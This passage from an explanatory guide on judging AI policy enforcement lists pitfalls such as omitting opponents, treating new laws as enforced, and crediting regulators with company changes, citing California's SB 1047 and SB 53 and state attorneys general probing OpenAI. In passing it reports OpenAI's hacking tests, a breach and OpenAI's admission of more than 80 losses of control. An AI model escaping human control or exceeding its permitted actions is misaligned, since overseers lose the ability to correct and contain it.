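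- Leaving out opponents. The sign is a map that names only people who want the pledge kept. In 2024, eight of California's representatives in Congress urged the governor to reject SB 1047, calling its concerns "hypothetical", before he vetoed it. At Hawley's hearing, Senator Joni Ernst argued that China would not pause if the United States did.
- Treating a new law as an enforced one. The sign is an entry that cites a maximum fine but no case. SB 53 had been in force for seven months when Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A bill is weaker still. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI development had only just been announced in September.
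- Crediting an enforcer with something the company would have done anyway. The sign is a change that came before the intervention. The attorneys general demanded on 3 August that OpenAI stop its dangerous hacking tests, but OpenAI had blocked the test involved two weeks earlier. It also announced a slower pace of development the week before Alabama's subpoena, according to Insurance Journal's *Alabama AG Launches Probe Into OpenAI After Hugging Face Breach* (2026).

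OpenAI's admission of more than 80 losses of control fits better under California's attorney general, because the company made it to his investigators.

Dates can also make an enforcer look less influential than it was, because companies may act early to avoid trouble. Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026) reported that California's attorney general was already building an AI accountability programme in February. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026) reported that a coalition of attorneys general had begun a wide-ranging investigation of OpenAI by mid-June. OpenAI had reason to expect questions from the states when it disclosed its role in July, and this may have made it more open. Its internal messages from that week would be better evidence than the dates, and California's lawsuit could uncover some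 of them.
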